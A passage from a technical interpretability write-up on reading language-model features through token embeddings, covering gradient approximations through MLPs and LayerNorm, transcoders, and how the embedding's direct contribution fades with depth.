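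Dunefsky and colleagues provide better evidence for such lists in blind case studies, where they tried to work out what a later feature responds to without reading any text that activates it. For one layer-8 feature, they traced the activation on a hidden text back to first-layer features and de-embedded those. The lists contained variants of the semicolon at the position where the layer-8 feature fired, years such as 1973 and 1966 one position earlier, and an opening bracket further back. A contributing layer-6 feature connected most strongly to two first-layer features whose lists contained surnames. One list had endings such as `kowski` and `owicz`, and the other had English names such as `Burnett` and `Hawkins`.

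From this they guessed that the feature fires on semicolons in academic citations. The texts that activate it most, such as `(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)`, confirmed the guess. The researchers had in effect used the lists to infer part of a text they hadn't seen, which is a harder test than finding a pattern in five tokens. The test is still selective, because the method follows only the features that contribute most, and a person can use the readable lists and ignore the others. Another blind case study, of a feature that fires on economic statistics, ended in a wrong guess.

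In six of the case studies, the researchers did not let themselves look at which first-layer features were active on a text, because the first-layer lists revealed so much. They explained that MLP0 features tend to respond to single tokens.

### Tokens, tokens in context, and context alone

Pre-MLP features differ in how much of their activation depends on the current token. The categories below have no sharp boundaries, but a direct list should be interpreted differently for each.

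| What activates the feature | Example | What the direct list shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current token, whatever comes before it | `'t` (probably) | The tokens that activate the feature | Contributions from heads that attend to the same token |
| A token in a certain context | "is" in theology or politics | The tokens it can fire on | The context it needs |
| The context, whatever the current token | Any word inside a quotation (hypothetical) | Nothing useful | The whole explanation |

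A feature can require both a token and a context even though its input is only a sum, because the bias sets a threshold. Suppose "is" contributes 2 to a feature, religious words contribute up to 2 through an attention head, and the bias is −3. Neither contribution is enough alone, but the two together can activate the feature. Because the contributions are added, a strong enough context can also make up for a token that scores a little lower than "is", which may be why the theological feature occasionally fires on other forms of "to be".

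When only the context matters, the token scores should all be about equal, as they are for positional features, so the top ten tokens mean little. The current token hardly matters if the difference between the highest score and a typical one is much smaller than what the attention heads contribute on a text where the feature fires.

Running the model on individual tokens doesn't solve this problem either. In *From Input to Output*, a layer-18 feature stayed at zero for every token in the initial scan and activated only after the agent added "Despite" to the context. That feature comes from a much later layer, but a first-layer head could make a feature depend on an earlier word in the same way.

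### How common each kind is in early layers

Measurements since 2025 suggest that features depend most on individual tokens in the early layers, but the proportions vary widely with the definition. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) measures the entropy of each SAE feature's activation over tokens, which is low when a few tokens account for most of the activation. In trained models, this entropy increases from layer to layer. The results also suggest that SAEs trained on models with randomised weights can learn simple single-token features. Such features therefore don't prove that the model has learned to detect a token, since the text alone can produce them.

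*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the strictest count of single-token features. It counts a feature as single-token if its second-highest activation is at least 30% below its highest and variants of one complete word make up at least 60% of its top twenty tokens. In GPT-2 small, 364 features qualify, including 331 in layer 0 and 17 in layer 1. The SAEs read the residual stream at the start of each layer, so the first MLP's input lies between the layer 0 and layer 1 readings.

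The 331 features are only 1.35% of the SAE's features in layer 0, which seems hard to reconcile with the remark about MLP0, but the definition excludes many features that a direct list would explain well. The complete-word rule leaves out pieces such as `kowski`. Dropping this rule raises the total across all layers from 364 to 4,227, and looser thresholds bring it to 7,171. If layer 0 had the same 91% share of these larger totals, single-token features would make up about 16% or 27% of its features.

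Even these figures are a poor guide to how often direct lists work. A feature for Polish surnames responds to many tokens, so it isn't a single-token feature, but its activation may still depend only on the current token. Before the first attention sublayer of GPT-2 small, the current token alone determines the activation of over 99% of features (all except the few positional ones), although only 1.35% pass the strict test.

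Cho and colleagues also report that single-token features are spread much more evenly over the layers of Gemma-2-2B, making up between 0.50% and 0.96% of the features in each of the first twelve. But they used a different detector for Gemma, which accepts only features above the 99th percentile of their own layer on one of its measures. This rule caps every layer at 1% and may largely explain the even distribution.

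A broader measure is whether a token can activate a feature without any context. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, ran each token through GPT-2 small with only a start marker before it. In layer 8, 76% of the SAE features responded to at least one lone token, and the other 24% need some context. At most 76% therefore depend only on the current token, because a feature that responds to a lone token may respond more strongly, or to other tokens, in context. Dooms and Wilhelm also found that features most commonly respond to lone tokens in early layers and to pairs of tokens in later ones, so the share that needs context is probably smaller near the first layer.

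The proportions also depend on whether the features come from an SAE or a transcoder. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random SAE features and 50 random transcoder features, all of which read the MLP's input in layer 15 of Pythia-410M. They judged that 16 of the SAE features and 6 of the transcoder features fire on a single token regardless of context. The samples are small and the layer is far from the first, but the difference is a reason not to apply SAE counts directly to first-layer transcoders.

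Features can still depend on a small set of tokens deep into a model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) finds that, depending on the model, layer and dataset, 30% to 78% of the top-ranked features get more than half of their activation from just 30 tokens. Average concentration was highest in layer 27 of Gemma-3-12B.

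## Pulling a feature back through an MLP and a LayerNorm

The direct lists in GELU-1L can be no more accurate than the gradient used to pull each SAE feature back to the MLP's input. Pulling a feature back through an OV circuit is exact, but pulling it back through an MLP gives only an approximation that depends on the text.

### Why no exact vector exists

If the MLP were a single matrix W, a feature f at its output would have the exact counterpart W^T f at the input, just as with an OV circuit. But an MLP applies a nonlinear function φ to each of its neurons. Leaving out constants, the feature's raw score, before its bias and ReLU, is

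s(x) = f · MLP(x) = Σ_k (f · w_k^out) φ(w_k^in · x + b_k),

where neuron k reads the input along w_k^in and writes its output along w_k^out. (The GELU-1L SAE reads the neurons directly, so there the k-th entry of f takes the place of f · w_k^out.)

In the GELU models, φ is a smoothed ReLU. Its slope is close to 0 for very negative inputs and close to 1 for large positive ones, so a neuron's input vector matters a lot on some texts and hardly at all on others. Most SAE features depend on a great many neurons.

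A toy MLP with two ReLU neurons shows the problem. Suppose a feature's score is

s(x) = ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 1).

The first neuron uses the same vector as before, (1, 0.5), and adds 2 to the score for A and 1.5 to the scores for B and C. The second neuron is inactive for A and B but adds 2 for C. The total scores are therefore 2, 1.5 and 3.5, and no single vector describes how the feature responds to every input.

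### The gradient and its remainder

The researchers chose a text on which the feature fires and took the gradient of the score at the MLP's input x₀:

v = ∇s(x₀) = Σ_k (f · w_k^out) φ′(w_k^in · x₀ + b_k) w_k^in.

This is a weighted sum of the neurons' input vectors, in which each neuron counts in proportion to its slope at x₀. Taylor's theorem then gives

s(x) = s(x₀) + v · (x − x₀) + R, with R = ½ (x − x₀)^T H (x − x₀),

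where H is the matrix of second derivatives at some point between x₀ and x. If the remainder R is negligible, the score is v · x plus a constant, and the de-embedding W_E^T v ranks the tokens correctly. The remainder grows roughly with the square of the distance from x₀.

In the toy MLP, the gradient is (1, 0.5) at A and (0, 1.5) at C. The table compares the true scores with the predictions from each gradient, including the constant.

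| Token | True score | Predicted from A | Predicted from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The gradient at A puts A first, and the gradient at C puts A last. Both are correct descriptions of the MLP near their own token. The errors come entirely from the second neuron, which switches on partway between A and C. (A ReLU has all its curvature at that one point, while GELU spreads it over a short interval.)

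### Why swapping a token is a large step

When x₀ comes from a text with token a, the score of another token t predicts what happens when e_t replaces e_a. The step is the whole difference e_t − e_a, which is about 1.4 times as long as either embedding if the two have equal lengths and are roughly orthogonal. A gradient describes small changes, but tokens can only be swapped whole, because the model never receives a vector partway between two embeddings.

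One of the token lists for the GELU-2L dictionary feature that fires on the quotation mark `'` had `VERY` near the top. The researchers moved the second MLP's direct-path input in steps from the embedding of `'` to that of `VERY`, keeping everything else fixed. The feature's activation rose at first, as the gradient predicted, but then levelled off and began to fall, so the gradient did not correctly predict the effect of switching fully to `VERY`.

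Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the same approximation to get a much faster version of activation patching. Activation patching replaces one internal activation with its value from another prompt and reruns the model to see what changes. Attribution patching estimates that change from a gradient. In GPT-2 small, the estimates were good for attention head outputs but bad for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP. Nanda explains the bad estimates by the size of the change relative to the stream, and adds that the structure of embeddings is presumably more discrete than continuous. A token swap in the first layer is a large change of this type.

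The approximation can also produce false negatives. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two classes of failure that cause attribution patching to miss important components. In the toy MLP, the gradient at A leaves out the second neuron, so C ties for last place although it activates the feature most. Checking the top-ranked tokens in real prompts would not reveal this error, because C isn't among them.

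### Tests of the linearised vectors

The most direct test in the case studies was to add v to the MLP's input and measure how much the feature rose. This test used the `'t` feature and five prompts that begin with "The quick brown fox" and end in different words.

| Last word | Raw score | Raw score after adding v | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| testing | −1.45 | 1.44 | 2.89 |
| test | −0.95 | 2.46 | 3.41 |
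| eat | −0.64 | 3.72 | 4.36 |
| will | 1.11 | 6.16 | 5.05 |
| dont | 2.52 | 8.63 | 6.11 |

The score rose on every prompt, so v points in a direction that matters for the feature. But a linear function would have risen by the same amount, v · v, each time. The actual rise was more than twice as large for "dont" as for "testing". It was larger on prompts that already activated the feature more, which makes sense because v was derived from a text where the feature fires strongly.

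Results were similar for the GELU-2L feature. The researchers took its gradient on 48 texts spread over the range of raw scores and compared the gradient directions in pairs. The mean cosine similarity was 0.70 among the 24 highest-activating texts, 0.31 among the 24 lowest, and 0.11 between the two groups. The similarity jumped at about the point where the feature starts to fire, even though the researchers had left the SAE's own ReLU out of the gradient. They suggested that texts that activate a feature lie in one region of the input space, where the MLP behaves similarly.

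A cosine of 0.70 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so even the gradients from activating texts are far from identical, and this affects the token lists. For the same feature, the researchers compared the list from one example with the list from a gradient averaged over the top 100 texts. Of the 200 highest-scoring tokens in each list, 119 were in both. Averaging removes some of the quirks of a single example, but it can't remove an error that all the examples share. The researchers recommended it as a way to get one vector per feature.

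In another experiment, the researchers tested the gradient's predictions for many directions by adding the decoder vector of each first-layer SAE feature, one at a time, to the stream before the second MLP. They compared the resulting change in the GELU-2L feature with the predicted change, which is the dot product of the gradient and the added vector. The predictions were very accurate on the prompt `{'name': '`, where the feature fires strongly, but useless on `{'name': testing testing`, where it doesn't fire.

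For de-embedding, the approximation therefore works best close to the tokens that researchers already expect. Most of the 48,262 scores are for other tokens, and the list is appealing mainly because it can reveal surprising ones, such as ह for the `('` feature. The scores for these surprising tokens most need checking in a prompt.

The gradient can also give a misleading estimate of a whole sublayer's effect. For the `'t` feature, it gave attention a contribution of only 0.34, as mentioned earlier. But when the researchers replaced the attention output with one from a text where the feature doesn't fire, the activation changed by 1.12. The two numbers aren't fully comparable, because the replacement also changes what attention copies from the start marker and from biases. The researchers still concluded that the linearisation had been misleading, because the replacement includes nonlinear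 effects in the MLP that the gradient leaves out.

### Where to take the gradient

Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) developed a related method called observable propagation. An observable is a weighted sum of output logits, such as the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he". The method finds the feature vectors that influence an observable by carrying it backwards through the model, using transposed matrices for OV circuits and gradients for MLPs.

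They were concerned that an MLP might saturate on an input with an extreme score, leaving a gradient that is tiny or even points in an inconsistent direction. They therefore take one input with a negative score and one with a positive score, and use the gradient at a point between them where the score is zero. The case studies instead use texts that activate the feature strongly. The gradient at the zero-score boundary describes what pushes an input across it, which is arguably closer to what a reader wants from a list of activating tokens.

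Their results also show that a vector can predict a model's scores well without correctly predicting how much adding it will change them. One vector for GPT-Neo-1.3B was for a score of how much the model favours stereotypically female over stereotypically male occupations after a name. Across 600 artificial prompts, the stream's dot product with this vector predicted the score with an r² of 0.88. Dunefsky and Cohan then added enough of the vector to prompts with male names to match the dot product of a paired prompt with a female name. If the score had depended linearly on this dot product alone, its mean would have risen from −2.95 to 5.01. It rose to −0.55, about 30% of the way.

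Doubling the addition brought the score to 4.88, so the second half of the addition had more than twice the effect of the first. We can't attribute this to a single MLP, because the change passes through many later layers and the names also differ in other directions.

### What differentiating does to LayerNorm

One can pull a vector back through the LayerNorm before an MLP either by freezing the LayerNorm, which treats its divisor as a constant, or by differentiating it together with the MLP. In practice, differentiating can remove the part of the feature that a token list should show, even though it seems more accurate because it accounts for how the divisor changes.

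Dunefsky and Cohan derive the gradient. Let P be the projection that subtracts the mean. Apart from the learned weights and a constant factor, LayerNorm is Px / ‖Px‖, and for a feature vector n that reads its output, the gradient is

(1 / ‖Px‖) P (I − (Px)(Px)^T / ‖Px‖²) n.

The factor in front rescales the vector. P removes the component along the all-ones vector in both treatments. The remaining factor removes the part of n parallel to the centred residual stream, whereas freezing keeps that part.

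Suppose the model uses RMSNorm, which omits P, with n = (1, 0.5), and the stream at token A is A = (2, 0), whose root mean square is 1.41. Freezing the divisor gives the vector (0.71, 0.35). Differentiating through the divisor gives (0, 0.35), because it removes the component parallel to A, which here is the first coordinate.

| Token | True score after RMSNorm | Token score, frozen at A | Token score, differentiated at A | Predicted score, differentiated at A |
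|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.06 | 0.35 | 1.77 |
| C | 0.71 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 2.47 |

Token A activates this feature, yet its own token score falls to zero. The calculus is correct, because making A longer doesn't change the normalised vector. The last column adds the constant from Taylor's formula, so it predicts the score after a swap. The prediction correctly puts B above A but is far too high for C, which is more than twice as far from A. The frozen scores are closer for C. (They keep A's divisor for every token, so they still miss the reordering by token norm discussed earlier.)

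The zero for A is a special case of a general rule. Multiplying the whole stream by a constant leaves the normalised vector unchanged, so the gradient is orthogonal to the stream (v · x = 0). The contributions of all parts of the stream therefore add up to zero, however strongly the feature fires. Real models add a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so the actual sum differs negligibly from zero.

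The differentiated contributions therefore show which components would raise the feature if they grew slightly relative to the rest of the stream, not how much of the feature's score comes from each source. In the first layer, where the embedding is a large part of the stream, measuring contributions this way lowers the token's contribution in the chosen example.

### Measurements on the `'t` feature

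To measure how much the choice matters, the researchers compared the `'t` feature's gradient on each of the five "quick brown fox" prompts with its gradient on the same phrase ending in "doesn't".

| Last word | Cosine, frozen LayerNorm | Cosine, differentiated LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| testing | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| test | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| eat | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| will | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| dont | 0.96 | 0.82 |

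The direction is fairly stable across prompts when we freeze the LayerNorm, but changes a lot when we differentiate through it, probably because each gradient loses the part parallel to its own stream. On "doesn't", that part includes much of what makes the feature fire. On "testing", the stream points in a different direction, so the gradient loses a different part. The angle between the two vectors grows from 39 to 72 degrees.

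### Why LayerNorm looked harmless in a larger model

Dunefsky and Cohan had reported that LayerNorm hardly affects the direction of a feature vector. They compared three vectors in GPT-Neo-1.3B with and without differentiating through LayerNorm and found cosines between 0.998 and 0.999. They also proved a theorem that supports this. If n is drawn at random from a normal distribution in d dimensions, with d at least 8, the expected angle between n and the gradient is less than

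2 arccos √(1 − 1/(d − 1)).

The proof uses the fact that removing n's component along the stream leaves a vector whose cosine with n is √(1 − cos²θ), where θ is the angle between n and the stream. In high dimensions, a random vector is nearly orthogonal to any given direction, so this component is small. For GPT-Neo-1.3B, which has 2,048 dimensions, the bound is 0.044 radians, or about 2.5 degrees. The bound for RMSNorm is half as large.

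The same formula gives about 5 degrees for the 512 dimensions of GELU-1L, too little to account for the table above. For the angle between two vectors to grow from 39 to 72 degrees, at least one of them must turn by at least 16 degrees. A turn that large requires a cosine of at least 0.28 between the feature vector and the stream, about six times the typical value for a random direction in 512 dimensions.

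The theorem's assumption fails here because a feature that detects a token is not random with respect to a stream containing that token. It fires when its dot product with the stream is large. Dunefsky and Cohan acknowledge that their vectors need not be normally distributed. In the first layer of a small model, the embedding can make up much of the stream. The GPT-Neo vectors belonged to heads in layers 6, 15 and 16, where the stream is a sum of many more outputs and one feature is presumably a smaller part of it.

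Both results are therefore plausible in their own settings. Together they pose a problem for de-embedding, because the features that token lists describe best, first-layer token features, are also those for which differentiating LayerNorm does the most damage.

### Freezing and differentiating against zero ablation

The case studies also compared both treatments with an intervention. For each feature, the researchers set the output of either the token embedding or an attention sublayer to zero and recorded how the feature changed. They checked whether direct score attribution predicted those changes, using the 200 top-activating texts and another 200 spread evenly over the range of activations.

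| Feature | Agreement with zero ablation | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|
| `('` | Strong on both sets of texts | Little difference |
| "It is" | Strong when differentiated, none when frozen | Differentiating |
| `'t` | Good when differentiated | Differentiating, especially on the wider set |
| "is" in theology or politics | Weaker, but decent | Freezing, on the wider set |
| Dictionary value in GELU-2L | Decent on the top texts, much worse on the wider set | Freezing, slightly |

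Neither treatment wins overall. The researchers nevertheless recommended freezing LayerNorm where possible, mainly because of the unstable directions in the cosine test.

The "it is" feature makes this recommendation hard to apply. With LayerNorm frozen, its direct list is the readable one described earlier, headed by `is` and `are`. With LayerNorm differentiated, most of the top tokens make no sense, though `Is` still comes second. A person judging by readability would choose the frozen version, but its attributions bore no relation to the ablation results. So a sensible token list isn't evidence that the same vector gives correct contributions.

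But the ablation doesn't show that the frozen list is wrong, because removing a component also shrinks the stream, and LayerNorm scales up what remains. Suppose A is (2, 0) and an attention output adds (1, 0), so the stream is (3, 0). Its score after RMSNorm is 1.41, and the frozen contribution of A is 0.94. If A is set to zero, the stream becomes (1, 0), which normalises to the same vector, so the score doesn't change. Differentiation correctly predicts that removing A has no effect on the score, even though A points in exactly the direction the feature responds to.

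Zero ablation measures the effect of removing a token's embedding, which never happens in normal use, whereas a token list concerns the effect of replacing the token with another. The prompts in the previous section provide some evidence about replacement, since `is` activated the feature strongly and `are` barely did. These results support the frozen list's top token but not the size of its second score.

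### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Since 2024, researchers have been able to study models without this problem. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 small by fine-tuning it on 500 million tokens. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters, in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). They replaced the divisor with a fixed average, one LayerNorm at a time, and briefly trained the model after each replacement so it could adjust. On a filtered test set, the final models' cross-entropy loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparable model with LayerNorm.

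Baroni and colleagues then measured the error caused by freezing the final LayerNorm. In GPT-2 small, they computed each attention head's contribution to the logit of the correct next token with that LayerNorm frozen. They compared this with the head's direct effect, found by subtracting its output from the final stream and normalising again. The average error was 49% of the average size of the direct effect in GPT-2 small, 58% in a control model fine-tuned without removing LayerNorm, and zero in the model without LayerNorm.

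The zero follows from algebra, because the two calculations are identical once the divisor is constant. The 49% is more informative because it shows how far off the usual shortcut can be in an ordinary model. When a head's output is small compared with the stream, its direct effect is close to what differentiation predicts, so the error comes mostly from the part of the vector that freezing the divisor keeps. The result is about how removing a head affects output logits, and doesn't give the error of a token list for an SAE feature in the first layer.

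Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate. On 480 prompts about identifying the right name in a sentence, Baroni and colleagues patched the residual stream before each layer and compared the gradient-based estimates with the true effects. The average improvement from removing LayerNorm was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. They concluded that other nonlinearities probably limit the method. MLPs are an obvious candidate, but the patched signal also passes through attention, so this test doesn't show how much of the error comes from the MLPs.

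Using a model without LayerNorm would remove the need to choose between freezing LayerNorm and differentiating through it, but would not change how the gradient is taken through the MLP. The model's features would also have to be studied again, because the fine-tuning that removes LayerNorm changes the model. For example, the vectors at the first position lose the very large norms they have in ordinary GPT-2, and the model becomes overconfident.

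### A fixed vector from a transcoder

With a transcoder, one doesn't need the MLP's gradient, because the encoder vectors already act on the MLP's input and are the same for every text. One can therefore project an encoder vector f_enc onto the vocabulary without first choosing an example.

A transcoder also gives another way to pull back an SAE feature f from the MLP's output. If the transcoder's features have activations z_i and decoder vectors f_dec,i, then, apart from a constant,

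f · MLP(x) = Σ_i z_i (f · f_dec,i) + f · (MLP(x) − TC(x)),

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output. The dot products in the sum are fixed, and each z_i has a fixed token list of its own. The text determines only which transcoder features are active and how strongly. The gradient method, by contrast, merges the neurons into one vector in proportions that change with the text.

For the toy MLP, a perfect transcoder would have two features. One has the encoder vector (1, 0.5) and no bias, with token scores of 2, 1.5 and 1.5. The other has the encoder vector (−1, 1) and a bias of −1, with token scores of −2, 0 and 3. Together, the two lists of scores explain why C activates the original feature most. Neither gradient could explain this while also scoring A correctly.

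The price is the last term of the formula, the reconstruction error. Dunefsky and colleagues train a transcoder to minimise

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ_i z_i,

where the second term keeps most features inactive and λ sets the balance. A larger λ gives fewer active features on each text but usually a larger error. In the toy example, a transcoder that dropped the second feature would predict 1.5 for C instead of 3.5.

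Dunefsky and colleagues replace the MLP with the transcoder and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. By this measure, their transcoders did at least about as well as SAEs with similar numbers of active features. But even if predictions get only slightly worse, the error for a particular feature may not be small. The training objective sums the error over all directions, and most of it could lie along f.

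An exact token list for an encoder vector describes the transcoder, and it describes the MLP only to the extent that the transcoder computes the same output in the same way. This is most doubtful for tokens that were rare in the transcoder's training text, because errors on them would have added little to the training loss. An unexpected token near the top of a transcoder feature's list therefore needs the same check as one from a gradient, which is to put the token into a prompt, run the original model, and see whether the MLP's output changes as the transcoder predicts.

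## Features in later layers: what the direct path still carries

De-embedding a transcoder feature is as easy in layer 20 as in layer 0, but by layer 20, forty sublayers have added their outputs to the residual stream. The token's embedding is still one term of the sum, but it may be small, later outputs may cancel it, or the feature may respond to something else entirely.

With layers numbered from 0, the stream that enters layer l at position j is

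x_l = e_t + p_j + Σ_{k<l} (a_k + m_k),

where a_k and m_k are the outputs of layer k's attention and MLP sublayers at that position. A feature f that reads the stream there gets

f · x_l = f · e_t + f · p_j + Σ_{k<l} (f · a_k + f · m_k).

The first term is still the exact token score, up to normalisation. The outputs a_k and m_k also depend on the token, but the score does not capture that dependence.

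Giving the toy embeddings a third coordinate that is 0 for all three tokens illustrates what can go wrong. The table shows a position that holds token A.

| What the earlier sublayers did | Feature vector | Stream | Token score of A | Whole dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0.5, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Added to the feature | (1, 0.5, 0) | (8, 8, 0) | 2 | 12 |
| Cancelled the token's term | (1, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0, 5) | 2 | 0 |
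| Wrote to the third coordinate | (0, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 5) | 0 | 5 |

The token score is correct in every row. In the second row it accounts for a sixth of the feature's input, and in the third it does not help explain the feature. In the last row all three tokens score 0, so a ranked list would be as uninformative as it is for the positional features in the first layer.

### How small the embedding becomes

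The residual stream gets longer with depth, while the token embedding in it stays the same length. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple model of this growth. If each output is an independent random vector of length 1, the sum of L outputs has length about √L. If the embedding is counted as one more such vector, its cosine with the stream after n outputs is about 1/√(n + 1). With two outputs per layer, the cosine is about 0.58 after one layer, 0.22 after ten and 0.11 after forty.

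In real models, the layers' outputs tend to grow as well, which makes the embedding's share fall faster. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured the residual stream of Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths word problems and found that its norm rose rapidly with depth. Through the first half of the model, the layers' outputs stayed about the same size relative to the stream, so they must have grown in absolute terms. Their relative size dropped sharply near the middle and recovered only in the last few layers.

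*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) reports stream lengths in ordinary models up to 120 times those in models designed to limit the growth. It also notes that early in training, the layers' outputs can point in roughly the same direction as the embedding, which makes the length grow in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square root.

The norm of the residual stream doesn't show whether the outputs of later layers point in the same direction as the token embedding. If they do, a token list can still describe a feature well.

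Even when the token embedding is a small share of the residual stream, it can supply most of a particular feature's input. The feature reads only one direction out of thousands, and the sublayers before it may write little along that direction. Checking this requires comparing f · e_t with f · x_l for each feature, on texts where the feature fires.

### Models that change the residual connection

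Some recent models no longer use the plain sum. *LayerRoPE* (2026) divides the remedies for growing streams into those that limit what enters or leaves the stream and those that restructure it. One method of the first kind scales down each layer's normalised input by a factor that depends on depth, so the embedding keeps a larger share of the stream for longer. The token score is still an exact term of the sum under this method, whereas restructuring the stream changes the sum itself.

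The motive for restructuring is that an ordinary stream adds every output with a weight of 1. As *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains, each layer's share therefore shrinks as the stream grows. Chen (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, a technical report from the Kimi team, replaces the sum with a weighted average. *Depth Memory* (2026) writes the input to layer l as

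Σ_i α_{l,i} v_i, with α_{l,i} proportional to exp(q_l · RMSNorm(v_i)),

where v_0 is the token embedding, the other v_i are earlier outputs, and q_l is a vector that the layer has learned. The weights add up to 1. The token's direct contribution to a feature that reads this input is now α_{l,0} (f · e_t) instead of f · e_t.

The weight α_{l,0} depends on the token and on all the earlier outputs, so it can change the ranking. In the toy vocabulary, A scores 2 and B scores 1.5. If A's embedding has a weight of 0.3 and B's has 0.5, their contributions are 0.6 and 0.75, so B ranks above A. The weight can also be large in a late layer, which would restore a direct path that an ordinary stream would dilute.

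Memory-saving versions keep this possibility. They merge the outputs of neighbouring layers into blocks, but *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) still lists the embedding as a separate source. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model whose blocks each span four transformer layers. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Kimi K3 also uses attention residuals.

DeepSeek took a different route. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, build on hyper-connections, which widen the stream into several parallel copies, typically four. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses the same method in models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters and gives the update as

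X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l).

Each row of X_l is one of the parallel streams. Layer l reads the streams with weights A_l, B_l mixes them, and C_l distributes the layer's output F_l among them.

In mHC, every row and column of B_l consists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. If all the streams start as copies of the token embedding, mixing never weakens it, because averaging identical vectors gives the same vector. The direct contribution to a feature that reads the layer's input is then the sum of the entries of A_l, multiplied by f · e_t. These entries lie between 0 and 1, so the contribution keeps the sign of the token score. But the model computes the entries from the current stream, so they too can differ from one token to the next.

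The original hyper-connections put no such limit on B_l. In a model with 27 billion parameters, Xie and colleagues found that the product of the mixing matrices could amplify a signal up to about 3,000 times. The embedding's weight in a late layer of such a model could have almost any value, so we can infer little about the direct contribution there from a token score alone.

### Token identity fades with depth

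Later outputs can also cancel what the embedding contributed. Csordás and colleagues looked for this by measuring the cosine between each layer's output and the stream it was added to. A negative cosine suggests that the layer removes something from the stream, and a positive one that it strengthens what is already there. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine started near zero, became mostly positive, and was then largely negative until around the middle layers, where it turned positive again.

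These cosines are measured on the whole stream, so the layers could be removing earlier outputs as well as the embedding. Csordás and colleagues add that a single cosine is hard to interpret because models pack many features into overlapping directions, and that a layer can write new features at the same time without affecting the cosine.

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence about the token in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to identify the current token or one of its neighbours from the residual stream at each layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. On ordinary text, accuracy for the current token declined gradually with depth while accuracy for the next token rose.

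At the last token of a multi-token name or word, such as `Wars` in "Star Wars", the decline was sudden. Within the first few layers, the probes lost much of their ability to identify that token and the ones before it. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the individual tokens as it forms a representation of the whole name. They found the same pattern for 80,606 word endings in Wikipedia articles.

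The effect is clear on average, but it is a poor way to recognise individual words. When Feucht and colleagues used the loss of token information in Llama-2-7b to pick out word-like units in text, they recovered only 1.6% of the multi-token words in Wikipedia articles.

A failed probe is evidence against de-embedding at that layer, even though the embedding is still in the sum. The probe and the feature both take dot products with the stream, so if a classifier trained to recover the token can't do so, features that respond to individual tokens are unlikely to be common there. A successful probe is much weaker evidence for de-embedding, because it learns its own vector for each token and may be using information the first MLPs added about that token. The probes also provide little evidence about rare tokens, because they were trained on 428,000 tokens of text, an average of about 13 for each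 entry in Llama-2's vocabulary and 3 for each entry in Llama-3's.

Surname endings such as `kowski` and `owsky` are the kind of token whose identity the Llama models lose in early layers. If GPT-2 does the same, the token list that describes the Polish surname feature well in the first layer would describe a surname feature a few layers later much less well, because the residual stream would by then represent the name rather than its last token.

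*TokDrift* (2025) gives newer, indirect evidence. It changes the names and spacing in code so that the tokeniser splits it differently, then compares the last token's vector before and after. The cosine similarity is almost 0 at the input and rises with depth, so streams that begin with unrelated embeddings become more alike when the code means the same thing. Part of the rise may be unrelated to meaning, though, because the vectors in a layer can share a large common component.

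Csordás and colleagues also tested how deep into Llama 3.1 8B the information at each token position still matters. They replaced the residual stream at one position with an uninformative average and measured how much the answer changed. On a simple arithmetic question, every token mattered until about the middle of the model and hardly mattered after that. The replacement removes everything at the position, including what earlier sublayers have computed, so the raw embedding could have stopped mattering at a much earlier layer.

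### Features that lie far from every embedding

A feature may also have no particular relation to token embeddings. This would explain why Liu and Deng found almost no encoder vectors with coherent token lists after the first third of the layers in Llama-3.1-8B. It also fits the finding by Csordás and colleagues that the second half of the model mostly refines its next-token prediction.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, trained an SAE with an additional objective that pulls each decoder vector towards the closest token embedding, whose token becomes the feature's name. In layers 0 to 10 of GPT-2 small, 89–94% of the decoder vectors ended up with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to some embedding, and the SAE reconstructed the residual stream about as well as an ordinary one.

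This doesn't show that ordinary features lie near embeddings, because the training objective rewarded the alignment. It also doesn't show that the encoder vectors, which de-embedding uses, point the same way. A second experiment is more informative about the stream itself. Zhang and colleagues fixed the decoder vectors to be the token embeddings and trained only the encoder, and reconstruction got worse. The embeddings alone were not a good enough set of building blocks with 32 features active at a time.

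Zhang and colleagues also point out that every vector has a nearest token, even if it isn't close to any token. A name based on a low cosine therefore has little geometric support. Likewise, a de-embedding list always has a top token, even if that token matches the feature poorly.

### The direct path in GELU-2L

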